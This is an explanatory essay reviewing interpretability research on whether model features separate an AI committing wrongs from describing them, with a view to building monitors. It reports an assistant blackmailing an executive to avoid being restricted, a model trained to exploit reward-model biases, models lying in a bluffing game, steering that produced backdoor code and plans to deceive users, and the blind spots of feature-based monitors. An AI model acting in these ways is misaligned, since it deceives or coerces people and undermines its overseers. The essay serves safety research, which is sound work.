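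Natural language explanations also helped in an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Sparse autoencoder features picked out individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The explanations connected those habits to the biases behind them. AI agents found the root cause more often when they could read the explanations, but the features did not reliably help them.

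However, the explanations make false claims about the text at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Their accuracy on a classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. They are right more often about a text's theme than about names or quotations. This is a problem here because "this text is about blackmail" is a theme, while "the defendant wrote the threat" is the kind of detail they get wrong. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens. They could check only claims about the text this way, since nobody can look up what the model was representing.

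The training objective may explain some of these errors. If swapping Ann and Bob in an explanation barely changes the reconstruction, training does little to discourage the swap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well explanations separate true accounts from false ones. The explanations distinguished the true account of an activation from accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They distinguished it from fluent accounts with one to four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

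Researchers have begun to reduce the errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer to convey the range of activations that fit an explanation, rather than a single activation. This limited the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims near the end of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

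More accurate descriptions of a text don't necessarily reveal more about the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched 50 ordinary coding conversations for signs that Claude thought it was being tested, the explanations produced two false alarms. Both conversations were about designing tests, so the method apparently treated their topic as Claude's belief.

Bazzani and Mossing tested a similar distinction by giving the model Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 questions and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the explanation whether the square had misled it. The researchers determined whether it had by removing the square and asking the question again. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the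 method raised the scores. They suspect that the model's activity may contain little information about what it would have done without the square.

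## The view that the difference lies in what a feature causes

Bazzani and Mossing removed the black square and asked their model again to find out whether the square had misled it. Researchers can also remove or strengthen a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. This suggests another way to tell a feature for committing a wrong from one for describing it. On this view, a blackmail feature is for committing blackmail if it helps cause the model to blackmail someone.

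### Information and causal role

Chalmers summarises two grounds on which philosophers say that an internal state represents something. The first is information, which depends on what causes the state. If a pattern of activity reliably occurs when there is a cat in the picture, that is a reason to think it represents cats. The second is use, which depends on what the state causes. If strengthening the pattern makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also a reason to think it represents cats. Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves it unclear exactly what a state represents, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

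"Causal role" is a less confusing term here than "use", because using a feature in the causal sense has nothing to do with using a word instead of mentioning it. A model that writes a court report only mentions the defendant's threat, but it may well use its blackmail feature, in the causal sense, to get the quotation right.

Feature labels and probes mostly rely on the information a feature carries, while steering tests its causal role. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that combined probing with steering. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activity which squares held black pieces and which held white. When they changed the activity so that a black piece would read as white, the network's moves suited the changed board.

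Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns both grounds into tests. Activity carries information about a property if a researcher can train a successful probe for that property. To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to reduce it without changing the rest of the activity, then check whether the model does its task worse. Nobody knows how the later layers use the information, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. The change can also damage other information carried by the same activity. In Harding's example, a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children … at us". An edit meant to remove information about which nouns are singular might also damage information about which noun is the subject, and either loss could lead the model to choose the wrong verb.

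Harding adds a third condition, that a state must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close versions of the other two conditions but drops this one, which is still useful for the blackmail case. Harding calls a state incorrect, roughly, when it leads the later layers to process a text as though the text had a property that it lacks. On that account, a threat feature that is active on the court report would be incorrect if it led the model to treat the reporter as a blackmailer, for instance by refusing to proofread the article, but being active would not be enough to make it incorrect.

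A feature's causal role in what a model writes isn't enough to make an act the model's own, either. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says "I want to be alone right now", followed by the unfinished sentence "John feels". They removed the active features one at a time to find which most favoured "sad" over "happy". The two with the largest effects were features for wanting to be alone and for sadness. Both helped produce the answer, but the wish and the sadness were John's. So the causal view can separate reporting a wrong from committing one only if the effect it counts is the wrong itself, not just any effect on the text.

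### What clamping shows

When Templeton and colleagues clamped features named for wrongs, Claude often did something that fitted the name:

| Feature | Clamped at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times its maximum | Code with a buffer overflow, which also never frees the memory it reserves |
| Backdoors | Not given | Code that opens a port and sends the user's input to it |
| Scam emails | Not given | A scam email |
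| Secrecy | 5 times its maximum | A plan, written in a scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times its maximum | Extravagant praise for someone who claims to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 times its maximum | Racist tirades, alternating with self-hatred |

The unsafe code is the best evidence that a direction can cause an act. The program copied text into a space one byte too short, which is a flaw regardless of intent. Without clamping, Claude didn't make this mistake. The scam email and the secrecy result are harder to classify. An email that a model writes in a chat and sends to nobody could be a scam or a sample of one, and the secrecy result shows a plan to lie, which is different from lying.

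Another feature from the same study is active on errors in code. Strengthening it on a correct program led Claude to make up an error message. Lowering it far below zero on a faulty program led Claude to predict the output the program would have had without the fault. In these cases the feature affected whether Claude treated the code as faulty, whereas the unsafe code feature affected the code Claude wrote. The tasks were different, so a single feature might have both effects. But the labels "code error" and "unsafe code" don't indicate this difference.

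None of this shows that the features play the same role on ordinary text, where they never reach such values. Templeton and colleagues also clamped them in contexts where they would otherwise have been inactive. They caution that the hateful output doesn't mean the model would write such things when operating normally.

A made-up example shows how steering a feature can have effects that its ordinary activity does not. Suppose that a blackmail feature f never exceeds 3 on ordinary text, and that a later unit, ReLU(f − 4), makes the model write a threat whenever its output is above zero. Even when the model reads a vivid court report about blackmail, f − 4 is at most −1, so the unit outputs 0. Clamping the feature at five times its maximum gives 15 − 4 = 11, and the model writes a threat. The feature can therefore cause blackmail when clamped, but this unit would play no part in any blackmail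 the model wrote without clamping.

### Detecting without causing

A feature's activation strength is a poor predictor of its effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured which features most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest effects, but they ranked 70th and 97th by activation strength. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

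Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of tokens on this list among those that activate the feature most strongly. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model processes the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much more likely a token from the list becomes.

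The researchers scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both. For example, a feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", but its output score is near zero. When the researchers strongly amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if it had read "primary" and was continuing the text. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about somebody's hair.

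This distinction is close to the one the causal view needs, but the scores capture it only for particular words. A feature for sincere threats might shape a whole email without promoting any one next word, and would then score low on both measures. Middle-layer features did score low on both, and Templeton and colleagues took their features from a middle layer.

Choosing features by output score improves steering, though perhaps by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report. On the standard benchmark, that figure compares their results with scores that other researchers had obtained. In their own runs, dropping features with low output scores raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Scores roughly doubled on a simpler measure, which counts words from a feature's list in the steered text.

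Most feature labels describe only the text that activates the feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model a label and three sets of text generated under steering, and asked which set came from steering the labelled feature. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels written from activating passages, against 33% by chance. It reached 56.5% with labels written from the words that a feature's direction promotes, and did better still with the two kinds combined.

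One feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is active on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war". They also compared labels for what activates a feature with labels for what it promotes, using 100 features whose labels had passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. A feature labelled "blackmail" because it is active on crime reports might likewise promote words about the police.

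Dictionaries that are easy to interpret aren't necessarily good for steering. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 dictionaries on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a feature's description predicted which texts would activate the feature, and steering by whether strengthening a feature brought its concept into the model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant.

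The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298 on a scale from −1 (every pair in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order). This means that the more interpretable dictionary in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared or, in some cases, turned negative. These results are averages over whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a particular feature that detects threats would also cause the model to produce them.

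Experiments on single features come closer to that question, although they concern made-up answers and not wrongdoing. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused to answer. A direction that did produce refusals was nearly perpendicular to one that detected invented names, at an angle of about 83 degrees.

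Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found something similar in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature separated known from unknown names fairly well, correctly ranking a random pair of one known and one unknown name 81% of the time. But steering it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew.

The same direction can sometimes both detect a behaviour and influence it. Galeone and colleagues also found a direction that shows whether Gemma is about to wrap its answer in code-formatting marks and, when added, stops it from doing so. They warn against using the angle between directions to predict whether a direction that detects a behaviour will also steer it. They built a second formatting direction from the model's activity, and it was nearly perpendicular to the first, even though the first steered well. But other comparisons also suggest that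 the directions best for detecting and steering often differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, at a fixed level of side effects, the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour.

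A feature can be useful for monitoring without causing the behavior it detects, just as a smoke alarm detects fires without causing them. If a feature were active on every threat a model made and on none that it reported, but removing it changed nothing, then on the causal view it would not be part of making the threat. That seems right if the aim is to explain or prevent threats, but the feature would still be excellent for monitoring as long as the correlation held.

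### Removing the feature in matched cases

Researchers could test the causal view with pairs of tasks in which a model writes the same threat, once as its own and once as somebody else's. In one task, the model has access to a man's email account and writes him the threat. In the other, it writes a court report that quotes a defendant making the threat. The researchers would remove the blackmail feature just before the threat begins, let the model continue, and compare the effects in the two tasks.

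Suppose that, with nothing removed, the model sends the threat in 80% of the email tasks and quotes it correctly in 80% of the court reports. These are some possible results of removing the feature:

| Threats sent | Threats quoted | Probable role of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | It helps to produce the model's own threats |
| 20% | 20% | It represents threats in general, and the model needs it to write any |
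| 80% | 20% | It helps the model to report threats |
| 80% | 80% | It has no role here, or something else takes over when it is gone |

Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind using prompts about Kobe Bryant. When they asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead of the state capital, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, but removing those for California and Los Angeles made little difference. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

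A blackmail feature might activate more strongly in the email task than in the court report, in which case removing it would subtract more from the model's activations in the email task. Researchers would therefore need to remove equal amounts in both tasks and compare the results with those of removing other features of similar strength.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked in two small Gemma 3 models for features whose activity predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They set these features to zero, set them to their average or raised them, and used random features for comparison. Changing the selected features in the question or the answer options shifted the models' preferences more than changing random ones did. But it rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the direction of the shift wasn't stable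 across prompt formats or answer orders. A test for blackmail would therefore need many versions of each pair.

Removing features can also have a real effect of the wrong kind. Vicentino removed 200 features, only 0.3% of the dictionary, and got a much larger change than from removing 200 random ones. When a judge model checked answers about names the tested model was supposed to know, it found that wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Similarly, if removing a blackmail feature left a model unable to write a coherent email, the model would send fewer threats, and researchers who counted only threats would draw the wrong conclusion.

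The result is also ambiguous if removing the feature changes nothing, because a more specific feature could still preserve the threat. Chanin and colleagues' feature for the word "short", for example, contained part of the direction for words beginning with S. Removing every feature that contains part of the threat direction would come closer to Harding's condition, but it might also remove information that the model needs for the court report.

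The test also requires a model that sometimes blackmails people, because a model that always refuses provides no acts of blackmail to compare with reports of blackmail. Researchers could force such an act by clamping features, but they would then be studying behavior they had caused.

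## Who is speaking when a model writes

Comparing the threats a model makes with the threats it reports assumes that some threats are the model's own. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. If everything a language model writes belongs to a character it plays, or to the people whose text it learned from, a feature for the model's own threats would have nothing to detect.

### Playing a part

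Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model predicts how a text continues. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers can begin the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model then continues the script much as such an assistant would talk. Its training data also includes many stories about rejected lovers and rogue AIs, so a conversation that drifts in those directions can bring out those characters instead. On the role-play view, such a character made the threats, including one of blackmail, that users reported from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023.

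According to Shanahan and colleagues, a model has no voice of its own behind the parts it plays, as an actor does, and "it is role-play all the way down". They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions and finally names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it never had one in mind. They acknowledge that a chatbot could stick to one object if it wrote its choice in a hidden scratchpad. In the same way, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one.

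They conclude that a chatbot can't literally lie or make an honest mistake, because it has no beliefs for its words to contradict or express. On this view, the model writes lines for a character in both the blackmail email and the novel, whether that character is an assistant or a colonel.

### Passing on text

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others also deny that models speak for themselves, comparing them to libraries or printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism" and work out what it implies about meaning. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, so the copy's meaning is derivative. It would have the same meaning even if the page had blown into a faulty photocopier.

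Unlike photocopiers, models also write new sentences. To defend the library view, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another, such as Barack Obama's. The result is new and false, but it means something because people supplied both the name and the sentence structure. A program that drew individual words at random might produce the same string, but only by a fluke, so they don't count its output as a meaningful sentence. They think language models are closer to the name-swapping program. A model writes intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and it would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

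They are not convinced this is the whole story, however. When they asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and give true facts, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. The user might have supplied the reference by intending the name to stand for whomever the facts describe. But if a random process had produced the same prompt, nobody would have had that intention, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.

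The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for him. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should count such cases as evidence that models have intentions, though they don't try to prove the view itself.

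The library view also explains the content of a blackmail email better than its force as a threat. The phrase "the photos" could refer to particular photos because people had mentioned them in the man's inbox. But if nobody in the inbox had threatened him, the email had no original threat to copy. Copying a threat, as a photocopier might, also doesn't make a second one. Defenders of the library view therefore have to either say that nobody made the threat or find a person who did.

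### Whether AI systems can assert

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take chatbots seriously as asserters. Developers train them to be informative, which gives some of their sentences the function of being true. Chatbots also defend and explain their statements, and retract them when shown to be wrong. And they seem to move between acts such as asserting, asking, pretending and quoting. People worry when a chatbot answers a question falsely, but not when it writes something false in a story they requested, which suggests that they take it to present only the answer as fact.

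Critics deny that chatbots can make assertions because they don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't keep track of what their listeners think, or stand outside the norms that govern assertion. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the objection about norms. According to Williams and Bayne, they argue that a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction it for breaking those norms. This requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of chatbots' credibility, and training on human feedback may make some chatbots sensitive to it. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, and without interests, losing credibility can't be bad for them. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates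 itself after enough complaints, which responds to criticism without asserting anything.

Someone else might be asserting things through the chatbot. In an example from Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she makes in the shop is his. The company that runs a chatbot could be responsible for its statements in the same way. Williams and Bayne reply that a model usually generates its text without anyone having decided what it should say, so the assertion doesn't obviously belong to any person. This is even clearer in the blackmail case, since the man who gave the assistant access to his email presumably didn't want it to blackmail him. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can make sense of conversations with chatbots only if they attribute the commitments to the chatbots themselves.

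Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversations with chatbots as make-believe. A chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, but they do have meaning within the game, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. Cappelen and Dever, who take nearly the opposite view, suspect that theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings, and predict that a more abstract theory would cover AI systems. Williams and Bayne find neither position satisfactory, because Mallory puts chatbots in the same category as calculators, and Cappelen and Dever don't supply the new theory.

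They propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today meets some of the requirements for assertion but not others, so it may be a mistake to insist that she either is or isn't asserting something. They think chatbots are in a similar position, though with different strengths and weaknesses. Part of their evidence is that Marks and Tegmark found directions in two LLaMA models that track whether a statement is true, and that shifting the activity along them made the models treat false statements as true. A state that does this is at least somewhat like a belief.

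### An assistant's own threats

Even if models only play characters, an assistant's own threat still differs from one it quotes. An actor playing a blackmailer might threaten someone in one scene and read another character's threatening letter aloud in the next. The actor threatens nobody in either scene, but her character makes a threat in the first. Likewise, the assistant character makes the threat in the email and only quotes it in the court report.

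Shanahan and colleagues rely on such distinctions themselves. They say that a chatbot can make something up, say something false "in good faith" while playing an honest character, or deceive while playing a dishonest one, and that its behaviour shows which it is doing. Made-up answers vary when the user regenerates them, whereas an honest character's mistake stays the same, as when a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. A deceptive character adapts its lies to what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knew only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knew only its age.

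They also warn that a role-played act can do real harm once a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account. The colonel can't publish anybody's photos, but an email from the assistant reaches a real inbox. So the role-play view gives no reason to stop monitoring for threats. But if the assistant is one character among many, a model may represent the assistant's threats in the same way as any other character's, and a monitor that reads those representations might not be able to tell them apart.

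### Emotions of the present speaker

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated a similar question about emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories whose characters feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. There were 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, or 1,200 stories for each emotion. They calculated a direction for each emotion by subtraction:

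direction for "afraid" = average activity on the "afraid" stories − average activity across all the emotions

They then removed the parts of these directions that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of their measurements come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

To find out whose emotion the directions track, they wrote eight messages from users whose feelings should differ from the assistant's, such as one from someone nervous about AI. They measured the directions at the end of the user's message and again at the colon that opens the assistant's turn. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.11. The values at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to switch from tracking the user's emotion to tracking the assistant's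 before the reply begins.

The researchers also generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. By separating whose emotion it was from whose turn it was, they obtained four directions for every emotion:

| | On the human's turn | On the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

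The two present-speaker directions were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions, but present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Claude therefore represents a speaker's anger in much the same way whether the speaker is the human or the assistant. When the assistant is answering an angry human, Claude represents the human's anger quite differently. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no significant directions specific to the assistant, though they can't rule out that some exist.

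This fits the idea that the assistant is a character like any other. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns them into assistants, and said its effect on the role-play view was unclear. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the emotion directions before and after that training and found that their values correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Training changed how strongly some emotions were active, increasing gloom and reducing enthusiasm, but much of the pattern was already there.

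The other-speaker directions also seem to contain some of the present speaker's reaction. When the researchers added the present-speaker direction for fear after the greeting "Hi, Claude", the model wrote as if it were frightened, but when they added the other-speaker direction for fear, it reassured the user. The other-speaker direction for anger made it apologize, and the closest matches to that direction among the present-speaker directions were "sorry" and "guilty". The same model generated the dialogues, so what it had learned about how people respond to one another may have affected these results.

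If threats worked in the same way, Claude would have one direction for threats by the present speaker and another for threats by the other speaker. These are the values a monitor might expect:

| What the model is reading or writing | Present-speaker threat | Other-speaker threat |
|---|---|---|
| A user threatens the assistant | 1 | 0 |
| The assistant replies to that threat | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant threatens someone | 1 | 0 |
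| The assistant writes the colonel's line in a novel | Probably 1 | Probably 0 |
| The assistant quotes the defendant in a court report | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The chat format marks whose turn it is, so the user's threat is easy to exclude. But the format doesn't separate the assistant from the characters it writes about, and the emotion directions apparently follow those characters. The directions derived from the stories were closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. When a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that wants to preserve itself, the direction for guilt was active throughout. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the directions temporarily track a character's emotions when Claude writes a story and may return to Claude's at the end.

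A present-speaker direction for threats would therefore probably give a false alarm on the colonel. The court report is harder to predict, because the defendant isn't taking part in the conversation. While the model writes his words, the present speaker might be the defendant or the assistant quoting him.

### Negation and context across layers

What a direction represents also depends on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message, in which a user's marriage had been going "really hard" or "really good", followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. On the words of that sentence, activation along the happiness direction differed very little between the two versions in early layers but substantially in late ones. A threat quoted in a court report also has the same words as the original email but a different context, so the result suggests that researchers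 looking for the effect of quotation would be more likely to find it in later layers.

They also compared users who said they were feeling a certain emotion with users who said they were not. At the word for the emotion, the values in early layers were similar in both cases. By the late layers, the value had dropped to near zero for users who denied the emotion but had stayed high for the others. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, the values differed even in early layers. At the colon before the reply, they differed only in later layers.

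An early-layer feature might therefore activate on the word "blackmail" in "This is not blackmail", even though the model takes the "not" into account soon afterwards. Someone who checked only that word in that layer would wrongly conclude that the model ignores negation. Denial is only one way of changing who is committed to a claim, and these results don't show that a model handles quotation or irony at the same depth.

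Another 16 texts described two people with different emotions and then mentioned both again. When a later "her" referred to a calm friend, for example, the direction for calm was weak in early layers and stronger in later ones, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve an emotion through its connection with a person, which fits the research on binding. A threat feature that behaved like this might reactivate at the words "the defendant" in a sentence about his lawyer, several paragraphs after the quotation.

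### The search for a lasting state

A state that belonged to the assistant and lasted for the whole conversation would make monitoring much easier. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state of this kind. They generated texts in which a preamble describes how a character feels, and trained a probe to identify that emotion from the activity on the character's own words. The texts were of five kinds, and the probe had to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. These are its results on the 10% of texts that they held back from training:

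| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

In the last two rows, the character has one emotion and writes or talks about another, which is close to the distinction between use and mention. The researchers suspect that the probe picked up quirks of the training texts, even though its accuracy of 76% or 83% suggests that it found the speaker's own state. When they ran it on ordinary documents, its values were very low, and the passages with the highest values had little recognisable emotional content.

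The low score on neutral topics is consistent with this. The researchers used ready-made dialogues for those texts, and a model wrote only the preamble. For the other kinds of text, a model that was given the character's emotion also wrote the character's words, which may therefore contain clues to that emotion. A probe that distinguishes sincere threats from quoted ones could fail in the same way if a model had written all the examples, so it would need a test on ordinary text too.

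Despite the negative result, Claude could still have a lasting representation of a character's emotion that a linear probe can't read. It could also leave the information at earlier tokens and use attention to look it up when needed, so it wouldn't have to represent the emotion at every token.

The search did find directions for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't show. The researchers used dialogues that paired each of the 15 emotions with a different displayed one, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs. The direction for unexpressed anger is active when people who have reason to be angry say "I am not angry". These directions overlapped very little with the ordinary directions for the same emotions, and strengthening them typically made characters deny their feelings. So a model can have a separate direction for an emotion that somebody is holding back, much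 as a dictionary might have a combined feature for a threat that somebody is quoting.

### Desperation and blackmail

The study also included a version of the blackmail test about Kyle's affair, in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant that Kyle is about to restrict. The direction for desperation was active when Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair private, and again when Alex reasoned towards blackmailing Kyle. The direction tracked both characters' desperation, so its strength alone would not show whose desperation it was.

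Steering with this direction increased the rate of blackmail, and steering with the direction for calm reduced it. In one scenario, the model blackmailed Kyle 22% of the time without steering. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version treated the scenario as a possible test too often to blackmail anyone. The steering changes were at most a tenth of the average length of the activity vector. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it would be wrong to dismiss these directions as mere character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the assistant. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the role-play view reassuring, since the character's desperation affected its behavior.

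Alex's blackmail email was calm and professional in tone. As Alex wrote it, the direction for unexpressed anger was active while the ordinary direction for anger was fairly inactive. But steering with the directions for unexpressed emotions had little or no effect on the blackmail rate, so these directions, too, can be active during an act without doing much to cause it.

All of these are averaged directions for emotions in a single model, and the researchers chose the emotions in advance. They are not autoencoder features, and a dictionary trained on the same activity might not separate the present speaker from the other one. An emotion is also different from an act of wrongdoing, since people can make threats calmly and most desperate people don't blackmail anyone. Some research suggests that models represent more than emotions in this way. Zhu and colleagues, whose work the study cites,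 used a linear probe to read belief status from a model's activity, and changing the activity affected how well the model reasoned about what people think. But a belief isn't a threat either, so it remains to be tested whether Claude has separate directions for a threat it makes and a threat it quotes.

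## Whether features named for a wrong respond when the model commits it

Deception is a good test case because a lie usually contains no word for lying. "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether the speaker is lying or not. A feature that responds only to talk of deception should be inactive in both cases, while a feature for the speaker's own lies should be active only when the speaker knows the sentence is false.

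### Lying in a party game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of the party game Secret Hitler. The players secretly belong to two parties, and the Fascists win if their leader becomes president. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. Each model received a ready-made record of five rounds in which it was the Fascist leader. In round six, the other players nominated it and demanded to know its party.

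All 38 models lied at least once. Claude Opus 4, for instance, promised to answer "directly and honestly" and then falsely claimed to be a Liberal. The models were prompted to play "ruthlessly to win", and most played only a few games, so these results are weak evidence of how often models lie unprompted. But the game produces clear lies for testing features.

The researchers searched a public dictionary of Gemma 2 features for labels about deception. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, and it could have been responding to the game's hidden roles. A useful comparison would be the same game with the model as a real Liberal, who could truthfully give the same answer.

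These features may still be good topic features. The rules of the game mention deception by name, so a topic feature should be active there and inactive on "I am a Liberal". It's also debatable whether the models were lying in the ordinary sense. All the players know that bluffing is allowed, so the game weakens a speaker's commitment to what they say, and it might be correct for a feature for sincere deception to stay inactive.

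DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B. They turned more than 100 hand-picked features up or down in a version of the game about snails and slugs. The model kept falsely claiming to be a snail whichever deception feature they turned all the way down. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

They report three partial exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented a lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up one labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make a model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. So the effects on lying matched the labels only loosely.

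In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and gave a Llama model 149 prompts in which it acts as a stock trader with inside information. Feature activity for responses that made the trade formed a separate cluster from activity for refusals. They describe this as separating deceptive responses from compliant ones, but a trader can use a tip without lying. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", and an order for shares would differ from a refusal in these respects even if the trade were legal.

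### Many weak signals

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got better results by combining many features. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each gives an assistant some facts and a question, followed by a truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

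Cundy and Gleave selected 1,598 features whose labels matched keywords such as "deceit" and "fraud". They recorded each feature's highest, lowest and average value over an answer and trained a classifier on these numbers. Its AUC was 0.903, meaning it would score a random lie above a random truthful answer about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the model's original activations, before an autoencoder processes them, had an AUC of 0.993.

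This result is compatible with the inactive features in the party game. Suppose each of 1,598 features is active on 3% of lies and 2% of truthful answers, independently of the others. Each feature would be inactive on 97% of lies, but a lie would activate about 48 features on average, compared with about 32 for a truthful answer. A detector that flagged every answer with more than 40 active features would catch about 86% of lies and wrongly flag about 7% of truthful answers.

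Counting works because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With 16 such features, the averages would be 0.48 and 0.32, and counting them would be little better than guessing. Real features often respond to the same things, so each additional one would help less than in this example.

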